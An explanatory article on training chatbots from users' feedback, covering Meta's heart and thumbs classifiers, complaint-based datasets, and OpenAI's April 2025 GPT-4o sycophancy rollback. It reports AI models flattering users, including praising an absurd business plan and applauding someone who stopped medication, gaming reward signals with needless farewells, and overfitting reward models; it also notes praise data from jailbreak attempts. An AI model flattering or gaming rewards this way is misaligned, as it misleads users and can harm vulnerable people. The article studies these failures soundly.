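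To see whether the classifier could predict users' behaviour, Han and colleagues ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model on 10,000 fixed prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to block the release of a model that users would like less. But nobody had trained those ten models to earn hearts, and the correlation might not hold for a model trained to maximise the classifier's score, because of over-optimisation.

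### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3. They combined P[Love] with rewards from a helpfulness model and a safety model, both trained on comparisons by expert annotators. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and only the weight on P[Love] varied.

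| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million prompts. Hearts were rare, so a 28 percent rise means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive version and from about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, and some people give hearts far more freely than others. The true intervals are therefore probably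 wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Such percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero point. A drop of 0.25 means the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, since σ(0.25) is 0.56. That is a modest loss on any one answer, but the aggressive version showed it across the whole set of test prompts.

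The rise in safety violations probably came from the labels. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to limit violations.

Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it likely to be useful only for tone or style.

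Training on hearts also rewarded goodbyes, because users often give a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy learned to write farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the user was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

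The classifier correctly predicted that farewells often come with a heart, but the farewells did not cause the hearts. Meta had chosen hearts because they correlated with users returning, yet the policy learned to say goodbye to users. Han and colleagues did not report whether the new models changed how many users returned. They suggested counting P[Love] only for answers that the helpfulness model already scores highly, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

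### Four biases and a failed version

A second Meta team was more sceptical of such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, and it measured both breadth (how regularly people used the characters during a week) and depth (how much they used them if they used them at all).

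The team trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do: continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. It concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases:

- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. The classifier then prefers a long answer to a question about what the user meant.
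- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The classifier learns to reward flattery, a problem that Nie and colleagues compare with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and generating images. The classifier can do well by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer.
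- A user who was already pleased or annoyed carries that mood into the next rating. The classifier relies too much on the mood of earlier messages.

The activity and the earlier messages are the same for every answer to a given prompt. A classifier that relies on them adds roughly the same amount to each answer's score, which does little harm to the ranking but makes the classifier look better than it is. This may be true of P[Love]. On new conversations, it scored a message with a heart above one without 85 percent of the time, but the two messages usually came from different conversations, so it may have succeeded partly by recognising the kind of chat in which people give hearts. Late ratings and farewells harm the ranking more directly because they change which answer scores highest.

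The twelfth version, V12, showed what can happen when training optimizes a reward too far. A reward model trained on user traffic scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent for a successful version. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. V12 also overused emojis. In a week-long A/B test, it raised breadth by only 0.05 percent and lowered depth by 2.9 percent, whereas the previous version had raised breadth by 4.5 percent and depth by 18.2 percent.

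Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the user traffic they had trained the reward model on. They also cite V12 as a reason not to use clicks as a direct reward, but the evidence for that is indirect. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons, partly on conversations taken from user traffic, and they do not say how much classifiers of users' behaviour contributed to V12. The episode does show the value of a second reward model trained on different data, because the sharp disagreement between the two gave the team a warning before any user saw V12. The team later treated a win rate above 65 percent as a sign of trouble, and engagement rose again in the next three versions.

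From then on, the team used only two of the classifiers, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up, and in a smaller role. Several existing models wrote candidate answers, and the team chose the best using mainly the annotator-trained reward model's scores, supplemented by scores from the two classifiers. They then trained the next version to imitate the chosen answers. A biased classifier can do limited harm here because it can only favour an answer that an existing model has already written, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy can keep moving towards whatever the classifier overrates. Han and colleagues had also picked the best of four answers, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps with a model that kept changing, so small biases could add up.

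### Complaints in the next message

Most users never rate an answer, but they still react to it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked as they read answers. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. The user's next message is a more practical source of feedback. A reply such as "Make it shorter" or "that's the wrong year" shows that something was wrong with the answer, and often what.

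Before ChatGPT, researchers were already working on chatbots that learn from their users. Nie and colleagues list *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock and others, 2019) as an early case of training a chatbot on its own conversation logs. Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022) was a public chatbot meant to keep learning from its users. According to Han and colleagues, its successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from users' feedback and optional written criticism, which helped correct poor replies.

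Much of the later work relies on WildChat, a public dataset of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers offered free access to these models in return for permission to share the logs. Because the conversations took place on the researchers' service rather than in OpenAI's app, they include none of ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned users' complaints in WildChat into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The answer that provoked each complaint became the rejected one. To produce the preferred one, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, for example short and direct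 answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. Smaller models also wrote pairs of their own. The resulting dataset had 20,281 samples, and models fine-tuned on it did better on standard benchmarks and on a test built from users' stated preferences.

A single rating covers only one answer, so the method adds a second, but a model writes it and no user sees it. Some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-4 rather than from learning what users wanted. Shi and colleagues also instructed the model to make the new answer safe, because some users' preferences were harmful.

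*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people test anonymous models against each other. In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, but it was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o mini labelled whole conversations, it caught only 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

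Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Training a model to repeat praised answers would teach it to break its rules more often.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. A stronger model rewrote each disappointing answer twice, once using the user's complaint and once from the prompt alone. Training on the rewrites that used the complaint helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the prompt scored the complaint-based rewrite higher than the other 19 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when it was also given the complaint.

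One explanation is that complaints often add a new request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The feedback is useful for answering that user, but a model shouldn't make all pasta vegan. They used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 48 percent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

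They kept that 48 percent and challenged the idea that such feedback is too noisy to use. In one experiment they planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and wrote simulated feedback on them. In another they used real feedback from public conversation logs. A large and a small model then revised each answer, with and without the feedback, and a stronger model compared the two revisions. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should always have picked the revision made with feedback.

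| Errors and reviser | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Planted, small model | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real, large model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real, small model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback helped every time, but the judge model often failed to detect the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself, which would make earlier studies with model judges too pessimistic. The evidence from planted errors is stronger, because there the automatic check for whether an answer was fixed agreed closely with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real feedback the kappa was only 0.24, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the check. The experiments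 tested how well models revise answers with feedback, which does not show that they have learned to answer better without it.

### Scoring an answer by the reply it drew

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) went back to training a reward model, again on WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 percent were negative and only 1 percent were positive. To get more positive examples, the paper counted a relevant follow-up question as a good sign. This is debatable, since people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear.

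A language model sorted the follow-ups into explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4), and the researchers dropped those it could not place. That left about 186,000 rated answers. The reward model learned to estimate three probabilities for each answer: that its rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each uses the same loss as a click classifier, and the reward is

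R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. This method keeps the four levels in order without assuming that they are equally spaced.

Peng and colleagues describe their reward model as comparable or superior to conventional ones, but how it compares depends on the test. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 percent, below seven of the eight conventional models they compared it with. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better response regardless of style and length, it scored 69.7 percent, while the best conventional model scored 62.8. When they used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Llama model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model.

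They also argue that a yes-or-no classifier like Meta's cannot rank answers and so cannot serve as a reward model. Han and colleagues' test on Anthropic's data contradicts this, since their classifier ranked answers almost as well as a model trained on pairs.

Users often complained when the model had rightly refused a request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels from such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. The table shows the effect on a 4-billion-parameter reward model.

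| | With the 572 corrections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal to a sensitive request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer to a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The corrections restored the first ability but weakened the second. A few hundred angry replies had been enough to make the reward model give refusals low scores, and removing them made it favour refusals too often. One clear advantage of learning from users was that there were many of them. With the number of examples held constant, reward models did better when the replies came from ten times as many people.

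### Keeping the words

A reward model reduces comments such as "too long, but correct" and "short, but full of typos" to one number each, and the numbers may be the same. Two recent methods train on the words instead. One, described in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the policy a prompt together with the feedback that an answer received, and trains it to produce that answer. The policy learns which answers go with which reactions, so a user can later ask for the kind of answer that earns a particular compliment. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat strong methods that use numerical rewards.

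Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a language model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. They compare how likely the model is to write each token of an answer before and after seeing the user's next message. If x is the conversation, o the next message and y_i the i-th token of the answer, the training signal for that token is

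A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_1, …, y_{i−1}) − log π(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that the answer should be YES or NO only. If the model first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5, but gives it 0.05 when the complaint is added to its input, then A_i for the comma is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. Training therefore discourages the comma but not "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

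The method also doesn't need a program to identify which messages are feedback. If the user changes the subject and asks what 27 times 4 is, the model's assessment of its earlier answer hardly changes, so A_i stays close to zero.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from the WildFeedback collection. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on hard mathematics and coding problems. Copying the answers in the logs cannot explain these gains, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 percent. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations,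 not selected for feedback, still improved Qwen3-8B slightly on AlpacaEval and the instruction-following test, although its score on hard problems fell from 14.0 to 13.4 percent.

The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's models, so the Qwen models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. A company could apply the method to complaints about its own model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a user objects to a refusal and the model would comply after reading the objection, training makes it more likely to comply from the start.

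## Adding thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's reward in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it with a reward that included users' thumbs ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered them so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and described the company's internal decisions.

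### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained about the personality. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply to a Reddit user's deliberately absurd plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, according to the user, advised investing $30,000 in it.

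Another user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey, and it replied, "I am so proud of you", according to CNN (2025). OpenAI declined to comment on that case to the BBC's Tom Gerken (*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). Such reports can leave out earlier messages or settings that affected the answer, but OpenAI accepted the general complaint. It wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

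After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions. In the old prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe". In the new one, it instructed the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

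OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The old wording had looked responsible because of the prompt change, and especially because Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had blamed the system message in a post on X. The new prompt was a stopgap until OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. It began doing so on Monday 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours.

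### How the thumbs signal changed the reward

In its first post, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on "short-term feedback". In the second, it explained that it scores each answer with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. These measure, among other things, whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights affect what the model learns.

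For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy. For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI had responded to users' flags by collecting comparisons from labelers.

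An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The total reward is

total = primary score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on the thumbs signal.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
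| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.50 |

The totals are equal when 1.0 + 0.2w = 0.6 + 0.9w, which gives w = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Above that weight, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the honest one higher and its weight hasn't changed.

Flattery can become more common well before that point. Suppose OpenAI used a KL penalty, as it did for InstructGPT, with β at 0.1, and that the original model was equally likely to write either answer. Under the formula for the best policy, if the honest answer's reward is 0.4 higher, the policy chooses it 98 percent of the time. If w is 0.4, the difference shrinks to 0.12 and the policy chooses the honest answer 77 percent of the time. The flattering answer's share rises from 2 to 23 percent, although its total reward is still lower.

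The April update also included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that they may have caused the sycophancy in combination. To see how, keep w at 0.4 and suppose that some other change adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's score:

| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
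|---|---|---|
| Thumbs signal only | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Other change only | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The honest answer gets the higher reward after either change alone, but the lower reward after both. OpenAI tests many training adjustments separately before combining them, so it could miss a problem like this until it tests the finished model.

OpenAI has not said what the real weights in the reward were, what the primary signal was, or how it turned thumbs ratings into a score. It called its explanation an "early assessment". Employees were firmer, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they had examined the update's components and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test.

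It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. On 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it described the signal as an addition. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting ratings for years. OpenAI's two descriptions could both be true if it had previously used ratings differently, such as to choose training examples, or as a weaker form of reward.

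### Why the release tests missed it

The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts. The safety tests that could stop a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, rather than on well-meaning people who want advice on a bad plan. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not made that research part of the release process.

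OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy. According to The Decoder, it had already set out to make ChatGPT less sycophantic in its February 2025 Model Spec, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats OpenAI's lack of such a test as a sign that the company released the update too early.

The update did well in the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers trained many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways, then tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

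OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. User feedback therefore affected the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence for releasing it. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and get better ratings in the test. Meta's team could detect a problem with V12 using a second reward model, but OpenAI had no equivalent check for flattery.

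HH also did better on daily return, which was a different measure from the ratings. This casts doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, because a flattering chatbot may score well on that too, depending on how OpenAI measures it.

Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Even if a new version harmed all seven, the average rating would barely change.

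Some people inside OpenAI noticed a problem. Before a release, experienced staff talk to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some of these testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

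These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI meant only that nobody had recorded sycophancy as a formal finding. They agree that staff had doubts, that users in the test liked the model, and that OpenAI gave more weight to the users. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

It is unclear why users complained about a model that others had liked in the test. Goedecke, a software developer, pointed out that the developers complaining on Twitter were not typical ChatGPT users, and thought it plausible that ordinary users enjoyed the validation. He argued that the critics were reacting to flattery that was too obvious. María Victoria Carro, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, similarly told CNN that sycophancy reduces trust if it is too obvious. If they are right, users would be less likely to complain about subtler flattery, which makes complaints a poor way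 to detect sycophancy.

Another part of the answer may be that warm replies can be pleasant at first but become tiresome after a week. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A rollback to another flattering model

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

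If the thumbs signal first appeared in the April update, it cannot have caused the flattery in GG. It may have made an existing tendency much stronger, which fits OpenAI's cautious wording, but removing it would not have ended the flattery entirely. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

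Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can explain few of the crises over the spring and summer. The reporters did not trace the crises to any particular reward signal.

### What OpenAI did about its promises

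OpenAI's two posts contained a long list of promises. The main ones had mixed results:

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Train models to avoid sycophancy | GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a sycophancy score as one of its rewards |
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published test results for GPT-5 |
| Offer several personalities | By November 2025, users could choose options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
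| Let interested users try some models before release | Nearly 200 partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear |
| Block a release over bad behaviour, even if A/B results are good | Unclear |

OpenAI had proposed a test phase that users could choose to join. The early access described in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) only partly matches that proposal, because the card refers to "early-access partners" and their real use cases.

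OpenAI's clearest change was to train GPT-5 against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changing a model's system prompt is easy but has less effect than changing its training. OpenAI therefore scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real users' conversations, and made the score a reward signal. In the invented example with w at 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.3, so deducting more than 0.3 for sycophancy would put the honest answer first again.

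OpenAI then tested the models for sycophancy on fixed conversations, where a lower score is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. (One sentence in the card gives the first two figures in the wrong order.) In early A/B tests, based on a random sample of answers, the fast model's sycophancy was 69 percent lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users.

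These reductions are large, and the baseline is the latest GPT-4o rather than the version OpenAI had withdrawn. But a model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a similar score, and it might have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects. The figures from real traffic are stronger evidence because nobody chose those conversations to resemble the training data, though they also depend on how OpenAI identified sycophancy.

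OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance, which had been missing from its release process in April. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts before updating ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and reported that the update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. It published the safety results on 27 October.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed its older models from ChatGPT, which caused an immediate backlash. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI models, some people found GPT-4o more personable and human and GPT-5 stiff. GPT-4o later became available again. In November, OpenAI told developers that they would lose access to its ChatGPT version of GPT-4o on 16 February 2026, but emphasised that this date applied only to the API, according to a news item on Ground News' *What OpenAI Did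 When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

### User reactions after the rollback

OpenAI continued to use people's reactions to guide its products. GPT-5 in ChatGPT includes a router, a program that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router is continually trained on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer the responses, and whether answers are correct. The router only chooses between existing models, so users' reactions can distort its behaviour less than they could if they were used to train the model that writes the answers.

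OpenAI also continued to target usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable to measure, but HH had also done better on this measure, so it cannot separate useful answers from flattering ones.

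OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. The passage also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. Instead, the model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. OpenAI also added guidance on the use of memories, which it had suspected of making sycophancy worse in some cases.

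Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. The old one discouraged sycophancy, but it didn't prevent the April release, because no test checked whether the model followed it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, and is trying new training methods to teach its values.

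## Why training for users' approval can produce flattery and manipulation

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 fits a more general argument, which predicts flattery from any training on users' ratings. The argument has three steps:

1. A rating records whether the user approves of an answer at the moment of rating.
2. What people approve of at that moment sometimes differs from what is good for them.
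3. Training for high ratings finds the answers where the two differ, because some of those answers get the highest ratings.

The first step only describes how the buttons work, but the other two need evidence. Suppose a smoker with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether it is too late to quit. If it replies that there is little point in quitting now, the smoker may feel relieved and press thumbs-up. The harm comes years later, so the rating doesn't reflect it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a less obvious slow harm, which is that flattering chatbots make dealing with people feel harder over time.

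### How people rate flattering answers

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticized research on sycophancy for not measuring how people perceive it. Several experiments now measure this.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with live conversations, in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's and trusted the sycophantic model more. But the flattery also worsened their judgement, making them surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The studies measured people's intentions, not what later happened to their relationships.

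*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were told to flatter mildly or strongly. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent, the mild flatterer 45 percent and the strong flatterer 9 percent.

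Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about topics such as a four-day working week. They rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others. But the two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

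These participants were discussing opinions, so they were not knowingly choosing errors over accuracy. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that people generally rated neutral or mildly affirming replies above critical ones, but gave lower ratings once the replies became openly sycophantic. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o's critics were reacting to flattery that was too obvious. If so, training on average ratings should produce pleasant agreement rather than grovelling, which would make the sycophancy harder to notice. Telling people about it may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw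 a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

### Labelers favour agreement too

One reply is that companies can rely on paid labelers, who have no reason to enjoy flattery aimed at somebody else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a taste for agreement in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices with

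P(first answer preferred) = σ(Σ αᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if the first answer has more of feature i, −1 if it has less and 0 if there is no difference. The weights αᵢ come from the data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without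 an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher for 95 percent of all the misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096.

Anthropic's labelers were also closer to users than InstructGPT's were, since they judged replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophancy than hiring separate labelers, because a person who writes a mistaken prompt also judges the reply with the same mistaken belief. They did not test this. If the conjecture is right, separate labelers reduce the problem, but a labeler who shares the user's misconception will still favour agreement.

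### How optimisation finds the exceptions

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^{r/β}, where r is the answer's score and β is the price of drifting. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) Suppose the original model agrees with the user in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Let m_A be the average of e^{r/β} over the agreeing answers, m_C the average over the corrections, and Z the average over all answers. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

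p (1 − p) (m_A − m_C) / Z

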